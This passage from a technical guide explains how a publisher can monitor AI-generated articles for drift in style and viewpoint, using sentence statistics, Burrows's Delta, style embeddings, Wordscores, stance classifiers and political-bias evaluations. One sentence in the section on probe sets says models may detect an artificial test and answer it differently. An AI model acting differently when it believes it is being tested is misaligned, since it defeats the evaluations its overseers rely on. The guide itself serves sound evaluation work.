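The score divides the model's average shift by the standard error, so it depends on the number of texts as well as the size of the shift. Suppose the differences between two parts of a human text have a standard deviation of 5 points across 500 texts. The standard error is 5/√500, or about 0.22, so an average shift of 2.2 points scores 10, even though it is smaller than the usual difference between two parts of a human text. With 2,000 texts, the same shift would score 20. The standard deviation is therefore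 a better guide to how large a change is, while the standard error helps show how sure one can be that it happened.

The best model in English, a version of Llama 3.1 not trained to follow instructions, shifted about as much as the human texts did between their own two parts. In Czech, the best overall score was close to 40, only slightly better than the worst scores in English. Newer models may do better, but a publisher working in a smaller language should expect a larger initial gap from human exemplars.

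### Why a rolling reference hides slow drift

A rolling reference compares today's output with recent output, such as the previous 30 days. If the invented site's drift score rises by 0.0002 a day, after 250 days it is 0.05, or five standard deviations, above its starting level. But the previous 30 days are on average only 15.5 days old, so today's score is just 0.0031 above their average, and that gap stays the same however long the drift continues at that rate.

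| Reference | Gap on day 50 | Gap on day 100 | Gap on day 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at launch | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| All output since launch | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Previous 30 days | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

A rolling reference would have to cover 499 days to show a gap of 0.05. Using all output since launch as the reference is better, but it still misses half of the drift. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) found in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that most drift detectors use sliding windows, so a publisher installing standard monitoring software should check which kind of reference the software uses.

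Rolling references are good at catching sudden changes. If the provider replaces the model overnight, the whole jump shows up the next day, while gradual seasonal changes mostly cancel out. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting attacks on quantum encryption links, uses both rolling and fixed references because an attack that builds up slowly enough can escape the rolling comparisons but eventually shows up in the fixed ones. A news site could also use both, and judge by the fixed reference whether its output still follows the brief.

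### Recording versions and controlling changes

Each text in the corpus needs a record of its date, genre, subject and approver, along with the model, settings and version of the brief that produced it. The instructions alone can change a model's style considerably. In the benchmark by Milička and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo with ChatGPT's long system prompt wrote more like several newer models than like itself with a short prompt. Saving the full responses also matters, because there may be no way to produce them again if the provider withdraws the model.

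The measuring tools can also change. Li studied monitors in which one AI model judges another's output, and had the judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled texts. A lasting shift in those scores points to a change in the judge. This method correctly identified a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. The check is simpler for embeddings, because the publisher can store the embeddings of a few reference texts and recompute them every week. Anything beyond a tiny rounding difference means that the embedding model or its settings have changed.

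New output should enter the corpus only after an editor has read it against the brief, even if it was published without complaints. If software adds every published article automatically, the reference grows instead of staying fixed. User feedback can also change the reference, though less obviously. When users of Nautilus Compass mark an alert as false, the tool can multiply the weight of the anchor behind it by 0.7, so three such marks cut the weight to about a third. The tool tests revised anchors before accepting them, but newspaper editors who had grown used to a drifting style could still gradually suppress alerts about it by marking them as false.

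Even so, a fixed corpus must eventually change. The council might create a transport authority that no approved article mentions, or the publisher might revise the brief. *When Do I Recalculate My Limits?*, Wheeler's 1996 column on control charts, lists four questions from Perry Regier of Dow Chemical, and new limits are justified only if the answer to all four is yes: Is the process behaving differently from before? Is the reason known? Is the new behaviour desirable? Is it intended and expected to continue?

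These questions work well for a reference corpus. If the editor asked for shorter articles in June, all four answers are yes. If the articles on parking charges have stopped mentioning what the money pays for, the answer to the third is no, and the publisher should fix the system rather than change the corpus. The person responsible for the brief should make this decision, since a technical team under pressure to stop the alarms has a reason to say yes.

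An approved refresh should have a date, a new version number and a written reason. Running the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks shows how much of any fall in the drift score comes from the refresh. The publisher should also keep the original corpus and continue to score output against it. If the score rose by 0.0002 a day, a refresh every 90 days would remove a rise of 0.018 from the score each time. Each rise might look harmless, but after four refreshes the output would be 0.072 further from the original corpus, and only scores against that corpus would show the full change.

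## Measuring style

With a reference corpus, a publisher can check whether this month's articles read like the approved ones. Some measures count features that a reader could also count, such as words per sentence or uses of "but". Style embeddings can also reflect habits that nobody thought to count, but they are much harder to explain to an editor. Both kinds of measurement can shift when the subject changes, even if the style stays the same.

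### Features anyone can count

Sentence length is the simplest feature, and the monitor should record both its average and its standard deviation. A column that alternates between sentences of 5 and 35 words reads very differently from one in which every sentence has 20 words. Both average 20 words per sentence, but the standard deviation is 15 words in the first column and zero in the second.

Function words are the small words that hold sentences together, such as "the", "of" and "but". Writers need them whatever the subject and seldom choose them deliberately, so they often reveal a writer's unconscious habits.

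To catch repeated phrases, the monitor can list every four-word sequence and calculate the share of articles that contain it. Suppose "residents deserve better answers" appears in 4 of the 400 approved articles (1%) and in 30 of the latest 200 (15%). An embedding could easily miss this increase, because four words are less than 1% of a 600-word article. With thousands of phrases to compare, a few will become more common by chance, so an increase matters only if the phrase stays common in later batches.

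Other features are easier to interpret in groups. In a 1988 book, the linguist Douglas Biber counted dozens of grammatical features in many kinds of speech and writing, then looked for features that tend to rise and fall together. He treated each group as a dimension of register, the variety of language that suits a situation. His first dimension runs from contractions, "you" and verbs such as "think", which are typical of conversation, to nouns, long words and prepositions, which are typical of dense factual prose.

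To score a text, the monitor converts each feature to standard deviations from its average. It then adds the features at one end of the scale and subtracts those at the other. If contractions are 1.5 above average and nouns are 0.5 below, these move the column 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2 points towards conversation. An editor can understand "more conversational" much more easily than a distance between embeddings.

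Features like these also reveal generic AI prose. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) summarises work by Reinhart and colleagues, who used 66 of Biber's features to tell human writing from that of six language models. Their classifier identified the right source 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing. Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses (such as "raising concerns about cost") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often.

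Biber's features are much worse at identifying individual writers. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested a program that detects 96 of them. It scored 9 out of 100 at finding texts by the same author in a large pool, while counts of function words scored 43. A publisher can therefore use Biber's dimensions to describe a change of register, but needs another measure to check whether a columnist still sounds like the same writer.

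### Burrows's Delta

Delta combines many function words into one number. The literary scholar John Burrows published it in 2002 as a guide to who wrote a disputed text. For texts A and B and a list of n common words, it is

Delta(A, B) = (1/n) × sum of |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

where zᵢ(A) = (fᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here fᵢ(A) is how often word i appears in A, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of its frequency in a comparison collection. Subtracting one z from the other cancels μᵢ, so each word contributes the difference in its frequency divided by σᵢ.

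Suppose the hypothetical local news site compares one day's articles with its approved corpus. It calculates σ from daily batches written while the system was known to be unchanged. Frequencies are in uses per 1,000 words.

| Word | Approved corpus | New batch | σ | Difference ÷ σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 62.0 | 58.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| of | 30.0 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| but | 4.0 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

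Delta is (1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.0. "Of" and "but" both changed by 1.5 uses per 1,000 words, but "but" counts three times as much because its frequency is normally steadier.

This result is not evidence of drift. Delta ignores the direction of each difference, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. If the frequencies follow a bell curve, an unchanged system scores about 0.8 on average, and with only three words it could easily score 1.0 by chance. With 150 words that varied independently, a score of 1.0 would be about four standard errors above that average. Real function words don't vary independently, so the evidence would be somewhat weaker, but a publisher should still use a hundred words or more to make drift easier to distinguish from chance.

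A single article is also too short for Delta. At the approved rate, a 500-word article contains two uses of "but", so one extra use raises the word's frequency by half.

### How a style embedding learns

Researchers usually train style embeddings on sets of three texts: an anchor, a positive text that should be close to it, and a negative text that should be further away. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, used this loss, which training tries to reduce:

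loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive)² − d(anchor, negative)² + 0.1)

Here d is the distance between two embeddings. If the squared distances are 0.30 to the positive text and 0.35 to the negative one, the loss is 0.05, and training adjusts the model to pull the positive text closer and push the negative one away. The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to the negative text is at least 0.1 greater than the squared distance to the positive one.

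How researchers choose the texts affects what the embedding learns. For LUAR, an embedding from 2021, the positive text is by the same Reddit user as the anchor, and the negative text is by someone else. This training doesn't stop LUAR from using a text's topic as a clue to its author.

Wegmann and colleagues tried to remove that clue. Their positive text is by the anchor's author but from a different conversation, and their negative text is by a different author in the anchor's conversation. The text that shares the anchor's subject is therefore usually the wrong answer, but not always. Patel and colleagues show a case where the anchor and the positive text both praise a Spider-Man game, while the negative text complains that something has no Android version.

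StyleDistance controls for content more closely by using artificial examples. Patel and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 pairs of near-paraphrases for each of 40 features, such as contractions or the active voice. One sentence in each pair has the feature, and the other has less of it or none. In half of the training sets, the negative text is a paraphrase of the anchor, so only style can separate them. The main version of StyleDistance trains on an equal mix of these examples and the sets that Wegmann and colleagues used.

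Rivera Soto and colleagues compared these embeddings and several successors on English texts. Scores in the table are out of 100, and guessing would score 50 in the last column.

| Embedding | Finding an author's other texts | Matching style despite a distractor on the same subject | Recognising an author when the subject gives no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUAR (CRUD version) | 77.6 | 19.8 | 61.2 |
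| Wegmann and colleagues | 45.9 | 33.8 | 65.6 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.0 | 62.2 |
| STAR (2024) | 67.0 | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| MSR (2025) | 63.5 | 21.9 | 56.0 |
| mStyleDistance (2025) | 20.0 | 31.4 | 50.5 |

LUAR is the best at finding other texts by the same author, a task where subject matter often helps. A publisher usually wants a measure that stays stable when the news changes, so StyleDistance and the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues are better choices. StyleDistance scores higher than the Wegmann embedding, partly because it was trained on some of the benchmark's datasets. On a related score for ignoring content, removing those datasets cut its lead to about two percentage points.

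The multilingual models MSR and mStyleDistance aren't necessarily better than StyleDistance for languages other than English. On texts in six European languages, StyleDistance averaged 58.4, against 48.9 for MSR and 37.3 for mStyleDistance. But when Rivera Soto and colleagues truncated long texts instead of averaging the embeddings of their parts, MSR came first in the authorship tests they repeated. Publishers in other languages would therefore do well to test all three models on their own articles.

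Another recent approach trains a language model to predict directly whether two texts have the same author. *When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes et al., 2026) does this with Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model, on a new German benchmark called AVShift. With the full training data, Gemma beat both MSR and a classifier built on more than 4,000 countable features on all seven test sets. When every text had 500 words and the training sets were much smaller, MSR did best on reviews and stories, and the countable features did best on forum posts, but the differences from Gemma were not statistically significant. The imaginary site has only 400 approved texts, so it has little reason to start with the largest model.

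### When a new subject looks like a new style

Topic leakage is the effect of a text's subject on a measure of its style. Patel and colleagues tested style embeddings for it by giving each one an anchor sentence and two candidates. One candidate had the anchor's style but different content, and the other was a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. An embedding passed if it placed the anchor closer to the candidate in the same style. LUAR passed 3% of the time, the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues 22%, and StyleDistance 29%.

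All three scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so they usually matched the content instead of the style. StyleDistance's results also varied widely around its average, from passing 72% of the time for formality to only 20% for contractions. A publisher whose brief bans contractions should count them directly.

The embeddings scored much higher when content could not skew the results. In a version of the test that matched paraphrases with paraphrases, LUAR scored 86% and StyleDistance 87%. RoBERTa, a general language model not trained on style, scored 90%. Controlling the subject can therefore matter more than choosing the best embedding.

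A publisher can run a similar test on its own material:

1. Choose about 30 news events from the site's main subjects.
2. Write up each event twice at the same length, once in the house style and once in a contrasting style. The current model's output without the brief would do for the second. An editor checks that both versions contain the same facts.
3. Take a house-style article, such as one on parking charges. Compare it with the other version of the parking story and with a house-style article on floods.
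4. Count how often the house-style article on a different event is closer.

Suppose the cosine similarity is 0.82 between the two parking stories and 0.70 between the two house-style articles. The embedding has failed on that example because subject affected the score more than style did. If it fails on most examples, the publisher can check whether it separates the two styles when all the articles compared cover the same event. An embedding that passes this easier test is usable as long as the monitor compares articles on the same subject. The same test works for Delta, except that a smaller value means the articles are more similar.

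*Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) uses a literary version of this design. Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, while Félix Fénéon's *Nouvelles en trois lignes* covers many subjects in a single style. The study took 73 texts from each book, in French and in English translation. GPT-4o then rewrote Queneau's texts in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's texts in Queneau's styles.

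Researchers compared Fénéon's texts, which cover many subjects in one style, with Queneau's, which cover one subject in many styles. They ran all the texts through 12 embedding models and measured how widely each group spread around its average. Fénéon's texts spread more in 9 of the models in French and 11 in English. Subject therefore usually had a larger effect than style, though none of the models was built specifically to measure style.

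The effect of style was less consistent. In English, six models showed significantly *less* spread when the bus story was written in 73 styles than in one. The comparison was between translations of Queneau and text by GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's habits may have affected the result. A publisher can avoid this problem by having the same system write both versions.

### Taking the subject out of the comparison

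Matching by subject works without any assumption about how floods affect style, but it needs enough approved texts on each subject. Regression makes better use of a small corpus. For each feature, the publisher fits an equation to the approved articles:

expected value = b₁ × share of subject 1 + b₂ × share of subject 2 + …

Suppose approved flood stories average 14 words per sentence and council stories average 20. In a normal month, floods make up 10% of the coverage and council stories the rest, so the expected average is 0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.4 words. In a month when floods make up 60%, the expected average is 16.4. If the articles that month average 16.5 words, the larger share of flood stories explains almost all of the 2.9-word fall. If they average 14.5, it leaves 1.9 words of the fall unexplained. The same method works for each number in an embedding.

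Doshi and Li combined several such controls in *Writing in Symbiosis*, a study of how people's writing changed after ChatGPT's release. They balanced the kinds of chat server in their sample before and after the release, compared authors with their own earlier writing, and used regression to remove the effects of topic, as estimated by a 100-topic model. They report that the changes in style persisted after the regression, but don't say how much smaller they became.

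The publisher should fit the equation only to approved texts. If it also used recent output, and the system had begun to write in clipped sentences during the floods, the regression could treat clipped sentences as normal for flood stories and remove the change the monitor is meant to detect. Regression also can't correct for a subject that no approved article covers, so an editor needs to check the first articles about a new transport authority, for example.

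### Following a style through AI rewriting

Controlling the subject does not show whether these measures can follow a particular writer's style when an AI system imitates it. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), from the same laboratory as the Queneau experiment, tested this with 1,248 literary texts. These included 96 texts each from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, and 96 versions of a bus journey written by Stéphane Tufféry. The rest came from GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which each rewrote all of Tufféry's texts in the style of each of the other three writers.

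The researchers ran the texts through thirteen embedding models and measured how closely differences in the embeddings' spread correlated with differences in features such as sentence length, letter frequencies and the density of names. The largest correlation was 0.21 for the original authors and 0.18 after rewriting. A correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation, although the abstract describes the embeddings as "reliably" capturing the authors' features. Some trace of the features survives rewriting, but the evidence doesn't show that a general-purpose embedding could monitor a columnist.

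A simpler classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, worked better. It identified the author of 96.6% of the original texts held back for testing and assigned 66.4% of the AI rewrites to the intended author, compared with the one third expected from guessing. Counting function words instead gave 82.8% on the originals and 53.4% on the rewrites.

Some of that fall must come from imperfect imitation, but the subject also changed. The classifiers were trained on novels and then tested on text about a bus journey. Character sequences include pieces of names, so the first classifier may have recognised Proust partly by the names of people and places in his novels. A publisher should train such a classifier on approved and contrasting articles about the same events.

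The choice of measure can also change which model ranks as the best imitator. Mistral's and Gemini's imitations of Céline were equally recognisable when measured by character sequences, and GPT-4o's were much less so. But GPT-4o kept Céline's profile best when measured by the embedding correlations. A publisher choosing a replacement model should therefore decide which features of the house style matter before it looks at the scores.

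### Style embeddings against an AI judge

A publisher could ask a language model whether a new article sounds like the approved ones, instead of comparing numbers. Abbas compared the two approaches on 600 texts, 100 from each of six genres. Each text had a 500-word opening, the author's continuation, and continuations by GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. Each comparison paired the author's continuation with one of the models'. The numerical method used the embedding by Wegmann and colleagues to choose the continuation closer to the opening. The other method gave GPT-4o the opening and both continuations and asked which one a human had written.

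| Texts | Embedding, GPT-4o continuations | Judge, GPT-4o continuations | Embedding, Llama continuations | Judge, Llama continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 68% | 81% | 85% |
| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| Academic | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| Podcasts | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |

The embedding's overall lead on GPT-4o's continuations is statistically significant, but the judge's small lead on Llama's is not. The differences between genres are more useful. The judge was far better on fiction, where a continuation can have the right style but make little sense as a story. On podcasts, the judge chose GPT-4o's version two times out of three, while the embedding never made a mistake. Real podcast transcripts are untidy and the AI continuations were polished, so podcasts may have been unusually easy for the embedding.

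GPT-4o was worse at spotting its own writing than at spotting Llama's, which may mean that it treated its own style as natural. If so, a judge from the same family as the writing system could miss a drift towards that family's habits. The study used only one judge and one prompt, and GPT-4o is now an old model, though newer models aren't necessarily better at judging style. In a small test by Rivera Soto and colleagues of finding an author's other texts, GPT-5.2 put the right author first 59% of the time, while LUAR did so 83% of the time with far less computation.

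### Recognising an author years later

Human writers' styles also change over time. The AVShift dataset contains more than 150,000 pairs of texts from a German fan-fiction site, all written between 2004 and 2025. Kiefer and colleagues grouped pairs by the time between the two texts, from less than a year to nine or ten years. They tested how well their best model for each genre could identify whether both texts in a pair had the same author. They measured this by F1, which penalizes both missed matches and false ones. Guessing would score about 0.5 on these tests.

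For reviews, F1 fell from 0.90 when the texts were less than a year apart to 0.69 when they were nine or ten years apart. For forum posts, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. Much of the decline came early, after the first year.

Some of this may be topic leakage. Kiefer and colleagues chose each author's reviews from different stories and forum posts from different threads, but left in words about the subject. Someone who reviewed vampire stories in 2010 and detective stories in 2019 would be harder to recognise even if their style had stayed the same. The results therefore don't show exactly how fast a person's style changes.

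Old texts can be a poor guide to how someone writes now. If a column is meant to sound like a particular journalist, the approved examples should come from the period the publisher wants to reproduce, not from the journalist's whole career.

AVShift also offers a way to choose which features to count. Kiefer and colleagues gave each feature a stability score:

stability = 1 − (variation within an author across genres / variation between authors)

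If an author's average sentence length varies by 2 words across genres and different authors vary by 5, the stability of that feature is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. About 80% of the features scored above zero, but which ones were most stable depended heavily on the genres compared. A publisher could adapt the score by comparing its house style with its model's generic style instead of comparing different authors. It would keep the features that hardly change between its news reports and columns but differ sharply between its own articles and the generic ones.

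### Which measures to run together

| Measure | Best at detecting | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence lengths and phrase counts | Templates, sign-offs and changes of rhythm | Habits that are not on the list |
| Burrows's Delta | Broad changes in function words | Tone, layout and single phrases |
| Biber's dimensions | A move towards conversation or generic AI prose | The voice of an individual writer |
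| Content-controlled style embedding | Formality and combinations of habits | Small features such as contractions |
| AI judge | Tone and whether a story hangs together | Habits that it shares with the writing system |

Phrase counts, Delta and a style embedding take little enough computation to run on every batch. The embedding should be StyleDistance or the one by Wegmann and colleagues, whichever does better on the publisher's own two-style test. All comparisons should be between texts on the same subjects where possible. Biber's dimensions are most useful after one of these measures has changed, because they help an editor describe the change. An AI judge is worth using on a sample of columns or fiction, preferably one from a different model family.

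Keeping the results separate at first is better because their pattern can suggest a cause. If only the embedding changes, the editor should check for a new subject. If only a few phrases become more common, the system may be copying its earlier articles. A change in all three on matched subjects is much stronger evidence of drift, though people still have to read the articles to judge whether they fit the brief.

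All of these measures could miss the problem with the parking articles, because what changed there was the viewpoint.

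## Measuring viewpoint

A publisher needs separate measures for subjects, positions, wording and sources to catch a change like the one in the parking articles. Comparing whole embeddings helps little here because they mostly reflect the subject.

### Opposed articles with similar embeddings

Suppose a column in favour of rent control has the embedding (0.97, 0.24) and a column against it has (0.97, −0.24). The large number reflects the subject, and the small one reflects the side taken. The cosine similarity is

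(0.97 × 0.97 − 0.24 × 0.24) / (0.97² + 0.24²) = 0.88

so the columns look close even though they disagree completely.

Real embedding models have the same weakness. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three of them a claim and an instruction to find arguments supporting or attacking it. The best of the three, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, usually found the right subject, but 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved were on the wrong side. Adding a slower model that reads the claim and each argument together reduced this share only to 38.5%.

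Further training on opposed arguments cut the error to 2% on held-out arguments from the same dataset, but made the model worse at recognising the subject. On another test set, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side but addressed a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. A publisher using such a model should sort its articles by subject before measuring their viewpoint.

### The contrast axis

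A contrast axis keeps only the part of the embedding that separates the two sides. To build one, the publisher averages the embeddings of texts on each side, subtracts one average from the other, and divides the result by its length. This gives the axis u. If m is the midpoint between the two averages, the score of a new text with embedding x is

score(x) = (x − m) · u

Suppose the two embeddings above are the averages for tenants' and landlords' columns. Subtracting the landlords' average from the tenants' gives (0, 0.48), and dividing by its length gives the axis (0, 1). The midpoint is (0.97, 0), so the average tenants' column scores +0.24 and the average landlords' column scores −0.24. If a tenants' column then moves from (0.97, 0.24) to (0.97, 0.10), it has gone more than halfway to the midpoint, but its cosine similarity to its starting point is still 0.99.

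Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used the same subtraction inside language models. They averaged the models' internal activity for each of two opposed classes, then used the difference to adjust that activity while the models answered a political questionnaire. This shifted the answers in five languages, so a difference between averages can capture a political direction. But internal activity is not the same as the embedding of a finished text, so the publisher still needs to hold out some texts from each side and count how many fall on the correct side of zero.

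The axis reflects every difference between the two groups, including differences in style. If the tenants' columns are chatty and the landlords' association writes formally, a tenants' column would appear to change sides whenever its prose became more formal. Most of this problem goes away if the system writes both sides of about 30 disputes in the house style. An axis built from rent disputes may also be useless for disputes about a stadium, so each major subject needs its own axis.

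A score near zero can mean that an article gives both sides equal space or that it barely mentions the dispute.

### Four parts of a viewpoint

A single score can't cover a whole viewpoint. A housing column might support tenants in every article while writing about housing half as often.

| Part | Measure | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects chosen | Share of articles on each subject | Crime rises from 10% to 30% of coverage |
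| Positions taken | Average stance towards named proposals | Opposition to a rent rise becomes neutrality |
| Framing and wording | Wordscores, a contrast axis, or the share of articles with a required element | "Tenants facing eviction" become "non-paying occupiers" |
| Sources quoted | Share of quoted words from each group | Tenants fall from half of quoted words to a fifth |

For subjects, a simple measure of the overall change is

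change = ½ × sum of |share now − share in the reference|

Suppose the approved coverage is 30% housing, 30% transport, 30% budget and 10% crime, and this month's is 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%. Housing and budget each fell by 10 percentage points and crime rose by 20, so the change is 20 points, meaning that a fifth of the coverage has moved to a different subject.

Counting the words quoted from each source is a better measure of balance than counting the sources. A report can quote one tenant and one landlord but give the tenant 12 words and the landlord 90. A language model can list the quotations and their speakers, and an editor can check a sample.

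Specific requirements in the brief are the easiest to monitor. For example, suppose the brief requires articles on charges to explain what the money pays for. If 19 of 20 approved articles do this but only 2 of the latest 20 do, the publisher can identify the problem without using embeddings or a theory of political bias.

### Wordscores

Political scientists have a method for measuring viewpoint from word frequencies alone. Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, introduced Wordscores, which estimates a text's position by comparing its words with those of reference texts whose positions are already known. Each word w first gets a share for each reference text r:

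P(w, r) = F(w, r) / sum of F(w, r) over all reference texts

F is the word's frequency in a text. The word's score is the average of the reference positions A(r), weighted by these shares, and a new text's score is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often they appear:

S(w) = sum of P(w, r) × A(r)

S(text) = sum of F(w, text) × S(w)

In an example by Laver and colleagues, "choice" appears 10 times per 10,000 words in text A, which has a position of −1, and 30 times per 10,000 words in text B, which has a position of +1. The two texts' shares of the combined rate are 0.25 and 0.75, so the word scores 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5.

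Most words are about equally common on both sides and score close to zero, so texts' scores bunch together in the middle. If 10% of an article's words score +0.5 and the rest score zero, the article scores only +0.05. Laver and colleagues stretch the scores of new texts until they are as spread out as the reference positions. A drift monitor should use the unstretched scores, because the amount of stretching depends on the texts in the batch and would change from month to month.

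Wordscores also gives a standard error, √V / √N, where V is the variance of the word scores within the text and N is the number of scored words. If the word scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is 0.018 for a 500-word article and 0.004 for 20 such articles combined. Both figures are probably too low, because the formula treats every word as independent evidence, and an article about one eviction will repeat the same few words.

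The reference texts need known positions at both ends of the scale, and they should be long and similar in kind to the texts being scored. Laver and colleagues used the British parties' 1992 manifestos to score their 1997 manifestos, and the results agreed with published estimates of the parties' positions. For a parliamentary no-confidence debate, they treated the speeches of the government and opposition leaders as the two extremes. A publisher could use its most forceful tenants' columns as one extreme and a landlords' association's columns as the other.

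Wordscores gives every word a score, including "the" and "of", so a change of style can look like a change of viewpoint. The publisher can reduce this by leaving out function words or by using reference texts in the same style. Wordscores also doesn't separate quotations from the author's own words. A tenants' column that quotes a landlord at length to refute him will score closer to the landlords, so the method is better for measuring wording than positions.

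### Stance classifiers

An article can support a new stadium and oppose the tax that would pay for it, so editors need to measure its position on each target separately. *Stanceformer* (2024) defines stance detection as deciding whether a text favours, opposes or is neutral towards a named target. To build a classifier, editors label several hundred passages about the target, train the classifier on most of them, and use the rest to test its accuracy. *TATA* (2023) reports that classifiers built for particular topics often failed on other topics, so one trained on last year's rent dispute may misclassify articles about this year's parking dispute.

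Mistakes also distort the totals. Suppose a classifier correctly recognises a share r of the supportive articles and wrongly labels a share f of the others as supportive. If p is the true share of supportive articles, then

observed share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

p = (observed share − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a test shows that a classifier labels 80% of supportive articles and 10% of all other articles as supportive. If it then labels 38% of new articles supportive, the true share is (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 40%. This correction works only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on the new articles as it did in the test.

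### Do models' invented sentences lean left?

*Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on a classifier. In the study, four small or older language models answered a question about each of 21,727 US political news articles, using only the article as evidence. One program flagged hallucinations, which are statements that the article did not support. For articles from left-leaning or right-leaning sources, another program labelled the hallucinated sentences left or right.

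About 43% of these sentences got a different label from their source. Overall, 67.5% were labeled "left", as were 63.2% of even those with a right-leaning source. Wang, Cunningham and colleagues call this ideological drift, but they compared answers with their sources and did not measure change over time.

The classifier was trained on whole articles. It recognised 77% of the left-leaning articles and 70% of the right-leaning articles held back for testing. If it were equally accurate on sentences, and every invented sentence matched its source perfectly, between 23% and 30% would still appear to diverge, which is more than half of the reported 43%.

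But these error rates do not explain the leftward lean. If all the invented sentences from right-leaning sources had really leaned right, the classifier would have labelled 30% of them left, far below the 63.2% it did label left. With r = 0.77 and f = 0.30, correcting for classifier mistakes raises the overall left share from 67.5% to about 80%. Applying the correction separately to left-leaning and right-leaning sources lowers the share that diverged from 43% to about 37%.

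The bigger problem is that the classifier may behave differently on single sentences, and the study reports no test of this. Wrong dates and invented job titles have no political side, but the classifier could only label them left or right. Judging from the published percentages, about 40% of the sentences came from right-leaning sources. If none of the invented sentences had any political content and the classifier labelled two thirds of them left, the study would have found 67% left and 47% diverging, which is close to its actual results.

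Wang, Cunningham and colleagues reply that the classifier labelled only 53.4% of the test set as left, but the test set also consisted of articles. They omitted a centre category because it made the classifier less reliable. A better check would be to run the classifier on sentences that the source articles did support. If it also labelled 63% of the faithful sentences from right-leaning articles as left, the classifier would be the likely cause.

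For now, the study is weak evidence that the content models invent leans left. A publisher's own classifier should have a "no position" label, and editors should test it on passages as short as the ones it will score.

### Rating by a language model

A language model can rate a text's stance from a written description of the two sides, without labelled examples for each new topic. IssueBench, by Röttger and colleagues, uses this method to study political bias in writing assistance. It inserts political issues into templates taken from real chat logs, such as "Write an essay about X", and a language model rates each response on a five-point scale between two opposed positions. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) summarises IssueBench's main finding as persistent biases that vary by issue.

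Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, extended IssueBench to requests for information and opinions. Three language models, developed in China, the EU and the US, rated each response and settled the rating by majority vote. The measure is

lean = average rating − 3

so it runs from −2 for one side to +2 for the other. Refusals don't count towards the average.

The experiment compared prompts made from templates with prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote to imitate real requests. When asked for a piece of writing on climate change in a way meant to be neutral, GPT 5.4 mini had a lean of −1.56 (towards urgent action) with the templates and −0.06 with the imitations. Across 18 neutral combinations of topic and task, the responses were on average 0.48 from zero with templates and 0.07 with imitations.

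Chalkidis attributes this to some supposedly neutral phrases that suggest an answer. For example, "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine" can sound like a criticism of Russia, and human readers also took phrases of this kind as one-sided. This shows that the prompt can create most of an apparent bias. It doesn't prove that 0.07 is the model's true lean, because Claude's wording could also affect the result.

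The same problem can affect a publisher's probe set. The prompt "Report on the parking charges and the burden on drivers" is already slanted against the charges. Models may also detect an artificial test and answer it differently, though Chalkidis did not test this. Probes should therefore look like the system's normal assignments.

Responses to writing requests were the most one-sided, largely because the model did what the request asked. Chalkidis sees this as a reason to study other tasks when looking for a model's own stance. But if a tenants' union's brief asks for advocacy, the union needs to study writing requests, because it wants to measure how willing the system is to take the requested side.

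### Paired prompts and the companies' evaluations

In a paired-prompt test, an evaluator gives a system two assignments that differ only in the side it must take. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, the system must argue first that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, then that it weakens it. The evaluator checks whether both responses are equally detailed and engaged. In 2025, Anthropic automated this method to cover thousands of prompts, with Claude models as graders.

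Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The small gaps at the top mean little because one of the competitors made the grader. Anthropic also graded 250 of the prompts with GPT-5, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the prompt asked. Llama 4's score therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts a polite evasion as even-handed.

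OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more bias. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

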